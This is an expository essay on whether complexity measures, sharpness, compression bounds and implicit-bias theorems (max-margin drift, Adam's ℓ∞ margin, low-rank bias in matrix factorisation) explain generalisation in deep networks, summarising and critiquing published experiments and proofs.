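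They varied the learning rate, depth, width, number of training examples and data set. An environment is a pair of settings that differ in only one of these, such as a depth of 3 and a depth of 4. For each environment, they trained ten networks per setting from different random seeds and compared each network from one setting with each from the other, giving 100 pairs. They discounted differences in the generalisation gap that were within the noise. A measure's score is the share of pairs it ranks wrongly in its worst environment, and a coin flip would score 0.5. Across more than 1.6 million comparisons, all 24 measures scored 1, which means each was wrong every time in at least one environment.

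That standard is harsh, because one bad environment is enough to fail a measure and adding environments can only make its score worse. I would not conclude from it alone that all 24 measures are equally useless, and the breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some norm-based ones failed for shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based measures did best on learning rates. Changes in width were hard to predict partly because they had little effect. Only 328 of 4,000 width environments showed a difference in generalisation larger than the noise.

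The two studies disagree most about depth. In Jiang and colleagues' collection, the path norm predicted the effect of depth almost perfectly, with a τ of 0.934. In the later study by Dziugaite and colleagues, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth varied on CIFAR-10. They used different hyperparameter ranges, no dropout and a filter for noise, and they warn that such differences can lead to diverging conclusions. So the external validity of these rankings is limited too, even between two collections of small image classifiers.

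### A valid bound on the wrong quantity

Dziugaite and colleagues use a much simpler model, the support vector machine, to show why a measure taken from a correct theorem can fail when someone changes a setting. A support vector machine is a linear classifier with weights w. Training finds the smallest w that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, which produces the boundary with the largest margin.

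For a classifier with weights w, we can prove a bound on the test error that grows with the norm ‖w‖ and shrinks as the number of examples grows. The bound may also track the error well in practice. When the classes lie far apart, the problem is easy and a small w is enough to give every example a score of 1, but w has to be large when the classes nearly touch.

But if we divide w by ten after training, the formula gives a tenth of its former value and the classifier makes exactly the same predictions. The norm therefore can't cause the low error. It is a proxy for the distance between the classes, a property of the data, only because of how the support vector machine chooses its weights. The theorem still holds because it doesn't cover weights rescaled after training.

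Dziugaite and colleagues think such bounds may still be useful, because insisting on causal measures could exclude some that work in many settings. They want theorists to identify the environments in which the stand-in is reliable, which amounts to asking for a domain assumption in Musgrave's sense.

### Changing the optimiser

In deep networks, ordinary changes to training can break the link between a complexity measure and generalisation. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025, revised 2026) trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 small pictures of clothing. They compared gradient descent with momentum to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

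| Training | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| Momentum, learning rate 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | Starts near 0.1 and moves up and down |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about 10,000-fold |

The test error barely differed between the three. Trends over time were also inconsistent. After the network had fitted all its training examples, the path norm slowly declined with momentum but rose about a hundredfold with Adam. When Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels, the path norm rose at one Adam learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten.

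They offer a possible mechanism from linear regression, where they can calculate the trends. The ℓp norm of a list of weights is (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), so p = 2 gives ordinary length. If training picks the solution with the smallest ℓp norm, for p between 1 and 2, then the ℓr norm of that solution changes steadily with the amount of data when r is below a threshold of 2(p − 1) and levels off when r is above it. For example, the ℓ1.5 norm changes steadily if training minimises the ℓ2 norm, which gives a threshold of 2, but levels off if training minimises the ℓ1.5 norm, which gives a threshold of 1. A norm's trend thus depends on the optimiser's implicit regularisation as well as on the task. It is a conjecture that the same mechanism operates in a ResNet-50.

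A PAC-Bayesian measure that did fairly well in the earlier comparisons was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it had nearly the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though these tasks clearly differ in difficulty.

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, rather than on the trained weights. If that probability is relatively high, the architecture already favours functions like the one in the data, and the bound is low. On two-class versions of the three data sets, the bound was close to the actual error, ranked the tasks correctly and reproduced how the error fell with more data. It also rose smoothly as labels became noisier.

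To compute the probability, however, they replace the network with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that very wide networks with random weights approach. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the result can't reflect feature learning. It also doesn't depend on the optimiser or most training settings. Two networks with the same architecture and training set but different learning rates get the same bound, so it can't supply much of the ranking that Jiang and colleagues asked for. The bound is still useful for predicting how hard a data set is for an architecture.

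### Sharpness

Sharpness predicted generalisation best in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, and it is intuitively appealing. If the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, the shift should raise the loss less for a network in a wide, flat valley than for one in a narrow ravine.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had already found a serious problem with the usual definitions. Take a network whose nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiply the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next by α. The two changes cancel, so the network computes exactly the same function:

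f(x; αθ₁, θ₂/α) = f(x; θ₁, θ₂)

The curvature of the loss falls by a factor of α² in the directions of the first layer's weights and rises by α² in those of the second. With α = 10, the second layer's curvature is 100 times larger, and increasing α can raise it without limit. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because that volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network.

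Adaptive sharpness fixes this by scaling each perturbation to the size of the weight it affects. If a weight becomes ten times larger, so does its perturbation, and the rescaling doesn't change the measured sharpness. The best measure in Jiang and colleagues' table uses the same idea.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent networks, mainly against test error. Many were transformers, the architecture behind current language models:

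| Networks | Number | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Close to zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image and text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on several altered test sets |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to compare sentences | 50 | τ of at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Strong among networks with the same data augmentation; 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the version |
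| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | No strong positive relation; −0.68 in one version |

A negative relation means that the flatter networks did worse. The pattern did not hold even for ResNets on CIFAR-10 when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks trained with different data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), so size and architecture are not the whole explanation.

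Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, and higher rates gave flatter solutions. High learning rates often improve generalisation in ResNets trained from scratch, so sharpness looks like a good predictor there. When engineers fine-tune CLIP, however, high rates damage the features it learned from its much larger original data set, and the flatter networks do worse on unfamiliar images. The learning rate affects both sharpness and generalisation, which is close to the common-cause problem that Jiang and colleagues' average could not rule out.

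A small model shows why no single definition of sharpness is likely to work everywhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider a linear predictor whose coefficients βᵢ are each the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness of a solution is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. The solution (2, 0, 0, 0) is flatter than (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) by the sum (2 against 2.4) but sharper by the maximum (2 against 0.6). The sum is the better guide if the true relationship involves few inputs, and the maximum is better if it involves many. The right sharpness measure therefore depends on the data, and nobody knows in advance which one is right for photographs or text.

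Researchers are still trying to make sharpness a useful predictor of generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines a version that is invariant to reparameterisation, and reports that it tracks generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than ordinary sharpness does. However, only the ideal quantity is exactly invariant, and the estimate computed from data is approximately so. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) drops the general preference for flatness and proposes interpreting sharpness in light of the complexity of the learned function.

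Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, think that earlier studies lost information by combining sharpness and a norm in one formula. They measure the two separately and predict only that a network lower on both will generalise better. With suitable definitions, this prediction held in most of their settings, especially when they measured sharpness with fairly large perturbations and complexity from the network's outputs instead of its weights. The result is encouraging, but the test is easier to pass than one based on Kendall's τ, because the method makes no prediction when one network is flatter and the other simpler, and such pairs do not count against it.

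How well a measure predicts generalisation also depends on the test data. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. Measures that worked on clean images did not reliably work on corrupted ones, and some that had seemed weak became more informative. Sharpness was among the better individual measures, but Nakai and colleagues advise against relying on any measure without testing it on the expected kind of corruption.

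### Bounds that are not vacuous

Defenders of learning theory can reply that these are mostly the wrong measures. Some bounds do give numbers below 1 for real networks, and many of them are compression bounds, the kind mentioned earlier that favours networks with short descriptions. If P(h) is the probability that the theorist gave network h in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

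test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

If we fix a way of encoding networks in advance, we can set P(h) = 2^(−K) for a network h that takes K bits to write down. A network with 1.2 million weights of 32 bits each, trained on 50,000 images, then gets a useless second term of about 16. If the network can be compressed to 8,000 bits, the term falls to 0.24. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes typically can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because the labels themselves contain that much information, so its term is at least 1.07. This bound can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones, which the classical bounds couldn't do.

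*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) obtained some of the tightest bounds by training networks within a small random subspace of the weights and rounding the result coarsely. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) extended the approach to language models. Its bound depends on the number of weights per word fragment of training text, the variance of the loss, and the error from rounding the weights. When developers scale up models and data together in the most efficient way, the number of weights per fragment stays about the same, while the variance and rounding error fall. The bound therefore tightens as models grow, which is at least a directional prediction.

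In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson argues more broadly that overparameterised models outside deep learning can also fit noise and still generalise, and that established theory of this kind already explains why. A polynomial of very high degree can do so if a penalty discourages the higher powers. In his view, good generalisation comes from a "soft" preference for simple solutions within a flexible class, rather than from a small class. I find this persuasive as an explanation of why large networks can generalise at all, but we can't use it to predict which of two networks trained on the same photographs will do better unless someone can measure how far each can be compressed and show that the difference matters.

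Zhang and Louis found that the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues are tight mostly because of their first term, the compressed network's error on its training data. The compressed network made many such errors, and its training error rose towards its test error as the training set grew. The network's complexity, measured in bits or their equivalent, hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Because the complexity stays nearly constant, the second term shrinks as n grows, whereas the spectral bound did not. But these results suggest that the bound is close to the truth largely because it contains a measured error rate, and that this rate belongs to a compressed substitute for the network people use.

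Tightness alone is a poor test of an explanation. The error on held-out examples gives an excellent estimate of any network's test error, but Dziugaite and colleagues point out that, as a theory, it explains essentially nothing. It depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data, and identifies nothing they share with other cases.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any formula of a certain kind can work. It considers bounds that depend only on the training set, the trained network and the class of networks it comes from. If that class is flexible enough to fit any labels on at least twice as many inputs as there are training examples, no such bound can be close to the true error for every source of data and every training algorithm. In many cases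 the bound will be off by about 1/8 or more.

An example with 1,000 images shows why. Suppose 500 of them are labelled for training, and a network fits those 500 perfectly. If its answers on the other 500 are also right, its error over all 1,000 is zero. If the true labels of those other images are instead unrelated to its answers, and there are two classes, it gets about half of them wrong, and its error over all 1,000 is about 25%. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound is too, and it must be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

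Knowing the training algorithm helps, but it doesn't always make an accurate bound possible. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain families of tasks well, no bound can be accurate for it on every task. In one example with 11 classes, any estimate of the error is off by at least about 0.45 with a probability above 0.4.

These theorems cover all possible labellings, including ones in which the unseen labels are pure noise. They don't rule out that sharpness or another measure works for networks trained by gradient descent on photographs, and Gastpar and colleagues allow that sharpness might work in such a restricted case. They also accept that researchers can reasonably disagree about which published bounds their results cover and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. They ask anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised networks to specify the kinds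 of data or the training algorithms for which it is supposed to be tight.

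## Does the drift toward larger margins explain good test results?

A theorist needs to know which solutions training finds to say which networks a bound should be tight for. The best-known answer is the large-margin theorem mentioned earlier, which shows that gradient descent on a linear classifier drifts towards the largest margin although no term in the loss directly rewards one. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a 2022 survey, draws the usual conclusion that this drift can explain why the trained classifier generalises, because margin bounds on test error are lower when margins are larger.

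Experiments support the claim that margins keep growing after a network has fitted its training data. There is much less evidence that this growth produces good test results, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't.

### Why the hardest examples take over

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the theorem for linear classifiers. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, so that a classifier with weights w is right about example n whenever w·xₙ is positive. Suppose that some w is right about every example, and that gradient descent minimises the logistic loss Σ log(1 + e^(−w·xₙ)) with a small enough learning rate. Then, from any starting point,

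w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the max-margin solution that a support vector machine finds, scaled so that the smallest ŵ·xₙ is 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set, so the first term eventually swamps it and the direction of w approaches that of ŵ.

The weights grow forever because the loss has no minimum at any finite w. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. When the scores are large, the loss on an example is close to e^(−w·xₙ), and the gradient is a sum of the inputs, each scaled in proportion to that exponential. Take two examples with ŵ·x equal to 1 and 1.5. When w is close to ŵ log t, their contributions are proportional to 1/t and 1/t^1.5. The first example, which is the harder one, therefore has 100 times the influence of the second after 10,000 steps, and 10,000 times after 100 million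 steps.

Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, contribute noticeably to the updates. Gradient descent keeps adding multiples of these examples to w, and the max-margin solution is itself a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. The logarithm also comes from these updates, since steps of size 1/t add up to about log t.

### Squaring the number of steps

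The distance between the direction of w(t) and its limit shrinks as 1/log t, so halving it means doubling log t, or squaring t. Starting from step 10⁴, the first halving takes until step 10⁸ and the second until step 10¹⁶. At a hundredth of a second per step, training reaches step 10⁴ in less than two minutes, step 10⁸ in about 12 days and step 10¹⁶ in about three million years. The training loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t, so it drops by a factor of about 10,000 during the first halving.

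Soudry and colleagues saw this slowness as a reason to continue training after the training error reaches zero. Their theory also makes a less obvious prediction, that the loss on new data can rise while the error on new data falls. If the limiting classifier gets even a few new inputs wrong, its scores on them keep growing in the wrong direction, and the loss grows with them. They observed this pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data, and the validation figures come from held-out images):

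| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

This is a respectable success for a theorem about linear classifiers, but the table gives little support to the claim that margin growth causes good generalisation. Validation error had fallen 3.3 percentage points by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified some training images and its smallest margin was therefore negative. It fell only another 0.2 points over the next 3,600 epochs.

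### Networks with many layers

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights:

f(x; cθ) = c^d f(x; θ) for every c > 0

Such networks are called homogeneous. A network of d layers is homogeneous if its nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and it has no bias terms, the constants that engineers usually add to each neuron's input. Doubling every weight in such a network with five layers multiplies the output by 32. Lyu and Li therefore divide the smallest margin in the training set by ‖θ‖^d, so that rescaling the weights doesn't change the result.

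They proved that a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. For the exponential loss, the smoothed version is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^d. The hardest example dominates the loss, so this differs from the true normalised margin by at most log(n)/‖θ‖^d, which vanishes as the weights grow. The proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, because for training with finite steps it requires a network that is smooth in its weights.

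In Lyu and Li's main experiment, a four-layer convolutional network fitted MNIST after about 100 epochs, and its normalised margin then kept rising, reaching about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Growth was slow because the gradients shrank with the loss, so Lyu and Li tried raising the learning rate as the loss fell. This raised the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. A larger network on CIFAR-10 showed the same upward trend. Diaz-Rodriguez cites these experiments as a case in which researchers looked for behaviour predicted by a theorem in practical networks and found it.

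### A limit short of the maximum

The title of Lyu and Li's paper is slightly stronger than their result. They showed that the weights approach a direction satisfying the first-order (KKT) conditions for the largest normalised margin. Those conditions can hold even where the margin isn't the largest, just as a function can have a zero gradient at a saddle point as well as at a peak.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, found a network with only two ReLU neurons that ends up at such a point. It is trained on two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron gets no gradient and never changes, so the first neuron's weights grow until it fits both inputs by itself. These weights have to be large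 because the inputs point in nearly opposite directions.

To give both inputs a score of 1, the first neuron needs incoming weights (0, 2) and an output weight of 2, so the squared length of all the weights is 8. If each neuron produced the score for one input instead, the squared length would be about 3.9. Gradient flow therefore reaches less than half the normalised margin that the network could have. The limit isn't even a local optimum, because if the second neuron supplied a tiny part δ of the score on one input, the first neuron's squared length would fall by about 4δ and the second's would rise by only 1.9δ.

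In about 0.6% of runs with Gaussian starting weights, one of the two neurons starts out active on both inputs with a positive output weight, while the other is active on neither. Vardi and colleagues can make the shortfall as large as they like by moving the inputs closer to opposite directions, but that also makes this bad start rarer. A layer of several hundred neurons would almost certainly contain some that start out active on just one input. The example therefore refutes a general theorem but doesn't show that wide networks usually fail in this way.

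Their other results depend heavily on the architecture. Linear networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer reach the global maximum of the margin at any depth. A two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches at least a local maximum if, in the limit, no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero from any training example. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at different positions in an image, may not reach even a local maximum under that condition. For practical image networks, theorists have proved that the margin tends to grow, but not that it approaches the largest possible value.

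### More margin, same accuracy

Lyu and Li also recorded test accuracy as the margin grew. These are the figures for their MNIST network without bias terms (except in the first layer, where they do no harm to homogeneity), trained with the faster schedule:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin (×10⁻⁵) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 13.0 | 99.3% |
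| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 46.1 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 118 | 99.1% |

In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment, the margin grew about 21-fold while accuracy fell slightly. MNIST leaves little room for improvement at 99.3%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 also changed only slightly during the long run. The margin bounds remain true in both cases, but accuracy did not noticeably improve when the bounds improved.

Lyu and Li found that the extra margin did have a benefit, since an attacker had to alter both training and test images more before the network misclassified them. This is expected on the training images, because if the network's normalised score changes by at most β per unit of change in the image, an attacker must move the image by at least its normalised margin divided by β. So the drift seems to explain some robustness to small changes better than it explains accuracy on ordinary test images.

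The ordinary margin may be the wrong one. It also predicted little in the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Lyu and Li mention concurrent work by Wei and Ma, who defined an "all-layer margin" and reported that enlarging it did improve generalisation. That would support a margin explanation, but the theorems about gradient descent concern the ordinary margin, so a theorist would have to show that training increases the all-layer margin too.

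### Stopping before the limit

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) describe a setting in which reaching the max-margin solution does harm. Their inputs are Gaussian, and a logistic model with true weights w* assigns the labels at random, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit every training label, including the noisy ones. Gradient descent then moves toward the max-margin solution, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem.

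If training stops at the right time, the logistic loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the data set grows, and the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones. If training never stops, the weights keep growing and push every predicted probability toward 0 or 1, so the probabilities remain wrong and the loss on new data goes to infinity. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the loss and error on new data were both low at a suitable stopping time, then rose once gradient descent began fitting every label.

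The loss could be misleading here because, unlike the error rate, it depends on the length of the weights. Wu and colleagues therefore also proved a result about error rates. For one class of these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels exceeds the best possible error rate by at least a constant times 1/√(log n), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the permitted excess error shrinks.

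In this model, the useful regularisation comes from stopping while the weights are still fairly short. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after t steps with those that minimise the loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = 1/(ηt). The angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds are loose, but they hold at every stopping time and for any smooth convex loss. The useful regularisation therefore occurs at finite t, which a theorem about the limit t → ∞ does not describe.

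The stopping time in the proof depends on w*, which nobody knows in practice, though engineers can use held-out data to choose when to stop. Other theorists have proved that the max-margin solution generalises well in certain high-dimensional problems with noisy labels, but Wu and colleagues see no contradiction with their own work. They also don't show that early stopping helps when the labels are noiseless. CIFAR-10 has fairly clean labels, which may be why Soudry and colleagues' network kept improving slightly.

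### A precedent from boosting

Statisticians had a similar debate about margins in the 1990s, over boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, often small decision trees, by a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, concentrates each new tree on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. It often avoids overfitting even with many trees, which was as surprising then as the success of overparameterised networks was later. Schapire and colleagues explained this resistance to overfitting by the margins of the vote, meaning how far the votes for the right class exceed those for the wrong one.

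Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested the margin explanation by building arc-gv, an algorithm that converges to the largest possible minimum margin. He also proved a bound based on the minimum margin that was sharper than earlier bounds. On real data, arc-gv achieved larger margins than AdaBoost but usually had a higher test error. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete."

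In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) reproduced Breiman's main finding but disputed his interpretation. Margin bounds for boosting also depend on the complexity of the individual trees. Breiman had tried to keep complexity constant by giving every tree the same number of leaves. But a tree with eight leaves can be three levels deep if it is balanced or seven if it splits off one leaf at a time, and arc-gv had produced much deeper trees than AdaBoost. The higher test error was therefore compatible with the theory. This was an example of Duhem's problem, in which the faulty assumption was that trees with equal numbers of leaves are equally complex.

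Reyzin and Schapire still regard large margins as desirable, as long as they don't require too much complexity. This defence preserves the margin theory but removes some of its predictive power, because the margin alone no longer determines which classifier should do better. Later experiments on boosting also improved the margins while holding complexity fixed, and still found no improvement in test performance.

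The same difficulty arises in deep networks, because the earlier layers supply the features and keep changing as the margin grows, much as the trees changed between AdaBoost and arc-gv. A linear classifier's margin can grow while its features stay fixed.

### Adam and other departures

Engineers train many networks, including most language models, with Adam or a variant rather than plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so all the weights move by about the same amount, even if their gradients differ greatly in size.

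Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam maximises a different margin, the ℓ∞ margin, when it uses the whole training set at every step. This margin is the smallest score in the training set divided by the largest absolute weight, instead of by the length of w. For a single training input (3, 1) with label +1, gradient descent ends up pointing along (3, 1) and Adam along (1, 1). These directions give a new input (1, −2) scores of 1 and −1, so the two methods classify it differently. Adam also converges faster than gradient descent. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the proved upper bound on the gap to the largest ℓ∞ margin falls as t^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps.

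The proof leaves out a constant of about 10⁻⁸ that engineers add to the denominator for numerical stability. Earlier theorists had kept it and found that Adam ends up at the same solution as gradient descent. As training time goes to infinity, the gradients become so small that the constant dominates the denominator, and Adam stops adapting its steps. Real training seldom gets that far, and in simulations the theory without the constant fitted better. Keeping the constant made the earlier prediction less accurate, even though real implementations include it, because the theorists also assumed infinite training time.

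Gradient descent also keeps its usual margin whether it uses the whole data set or one example at a time. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* that Adam does not, so ignoring batch size is a sound negligibility assumption for gradient descent but not for Adam. With one example per step, Adam's denominator adds up the squares of separate gradients rather than squaring their average. If all the features of each example have equal magnitude, this sum is the same for every weight, and Adam converges to the ordinary max-margin solution. In general, the limit depends on the data set. In a test on ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam approached the ℓ∞ solution when it used the whole data set, but came closer to the ordinary one when it used one example at a time.

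Weight decay prevents the growth in the weights that the theorem relies on. With a fixed penalty on their length, the weights settle at a finite point, which Soudry and colleagues note is generally not the max-margin solution. It becomes the max-margin solution only as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

Most practical networks also have bias terms, which break homogeneity. If we double all the parameters of a two-layer ReLU network, the part of the output that passes through both layers quadruples, but the second layer's bias only doubles. Lyu and Li found that the margin grew in their networks with biases too. The growth in margin may therefore depend less on homogeneity than the proof does, at least in image networks of this kind.

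Separability is harder to do without. The theorems about margin growth apply only once a model gets every training example right, which a language model trained on web text never does. Developers also train on most of the text only about once, so new examples keep arriving and no fixed set of hardest examples can dominate the gradient. In Wu and colleagues' model, the average loss over new, noisy examples is lowest at the true weights and grows without limit as a classifier's weights get longer in any one direction. Training on a stream of such examples therefore doesn't push the weights to grow forever. The max-margin theorem may still apply when engineers repeatedly train a classifier on a small, clean data set, but it cannot explain why a language model does well after a single pass through its text.

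## Does training pick the solution of smallest norm or lowest rank?

The max-margin theorem applies to classifiers whose weights can grow without limit. Many networks instead predict numbers and are trained with a squared loss, which reaches zero at an exact fit. In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest weights. Theorists hoped that training a deep network would also minimise some norm, a single measure of size, and that this would explain generalisation. They tested the idea mostly on linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and it failed even for those networks. The earlier result that linear networks learn the strongest components of a task first has held up better.

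### Filling in a matrix

Matrix completion is the task of predicting the hidden entries of a table from the visible ones, for example viewers' ratings of films they haven't watched. The visible entries are the training set and the hidden ones are the test set. Any numbers in the hidden cells are compatible with the visible entries, so predicting well also requires a preference for some completed tables over others.

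The usual choice is a matrix of low rank. Every matrix is a sum of perpendicular patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and the strengths of these patterns are the matrix's singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If ratings depend only on how much each viewer likes comedy and how much each likes violence, the table of ratings has rank at most 2.

A norm measures the size of a matrix. It is zero only for the zero matrix, it doubles when the matrix is doubled, and the norm of a sum of two matrices is at most the sum of their norms. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The two norms can order matrices differently. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a nuclear norm of 7 and a Frobenius norm of 5, while one with singular values 6 and 0 has a value of 6 for both norms.

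If gradient descent adjusts the entries of the table directly, the hidden ones never change, because they don't affect the loss. When all entries start at zero, the hidden ones stay at zero, which gives the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm but is useless as a prediction. If we instead write the table as a product, W = W₂W₁, and run gradient descent on the two factors, the hidden entries change too, because changing one number in a factor changes a whole row or column of the product.

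The product is also a two-layer linear network, which turns an input x into W₂W₁x. A visible entry in row i and column j is the i-th output for an input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Theorists make the factors large enough to represent any table, so the architecture doesn't force the rank to be low. If the trained network still has low rank, the cause must lie in the training.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

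Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover symmetric 50 by 50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Such a matrix has 1,275 independent entries, so the measurements alone left most of it undetermined. With small steps and starting weights close to zero, gradient descent on the factors still recovered the matrix well, and its solution had almost the smallest possible nuclear norm. The nuclear norm was also low with only 25 measurements, which are too few to recover the matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training always reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm in the limit where the steps and the starting weights shrink to zero.

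They proved this for measurements that commute, meaning that multiplying any two measurement matrices gives the same result in either order, as with diagonal matrices. Training then stays on a curved surface, and in the limit of tiny starting weights, any exact fit it reaches there has the smallest nuclear norm. If the measurements don't commute, alternating small steps in different directions can carry the weights off the surface, and the proof no longer works. The measurements in matrix completion, which each pick out one entry, generally don't commute.

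*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extended the theorem to products of three or more matrices, still for commuting measurements. Under the theorem, training minimises the nuclear norm at every depth, which suggested that depth should not affect the solution. But in experiments on 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, networks of depth 3 and 4 predicted the hidden entries much better than networks of depth 2 when few entries were visible.

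Arora and colleagues then compared the trained networks with the solution that has the smallest nuclear norm. When few entries were visible, networks of every depth reached solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than that one. (Effective rank is a smoothed count of the singular values, close to 1 if one of them dominates and equal to 2 if there are two of equal size.) When many entries were visible, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm was also the original low-rank matrix, so experiments with that many entries could not have distinguished the two explanations.

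The theorem covered only commuting measurements. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that the result would also hold without this restriction, but two years later that looked unlikely.

### Strong components first

An older calculation helps explain the low effective rank. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a linear network with one hidden layer. They broke the correlation between inputs and outputs into its components, each with a strength s (a singular value), and followed the strength u of each component in the network. Under their assumptions,

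τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one over the learning rate. The factor (s − u) is the remaining error. The factor u appears because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights of the other, so a component that is weak in both layers grows slowly. Its strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau and then a rapid rise, and it gets halfway to s at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

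where u₀ is its starting strength. For u₀ = 10⁻⁶, a component of strength 4 is half learned at 1.9τ, and one of strength 1 at 6.9τ. When the stronger one is halfway, the weaker has reached only about 0.00004. In a linear network without a hidden layer, the equation is τ du/dt = s − u, and every component is half learned at 0.69τ. Learning in stages therefore depends on having at least two layers, even though the second layer doesn't let the network represent anything new.

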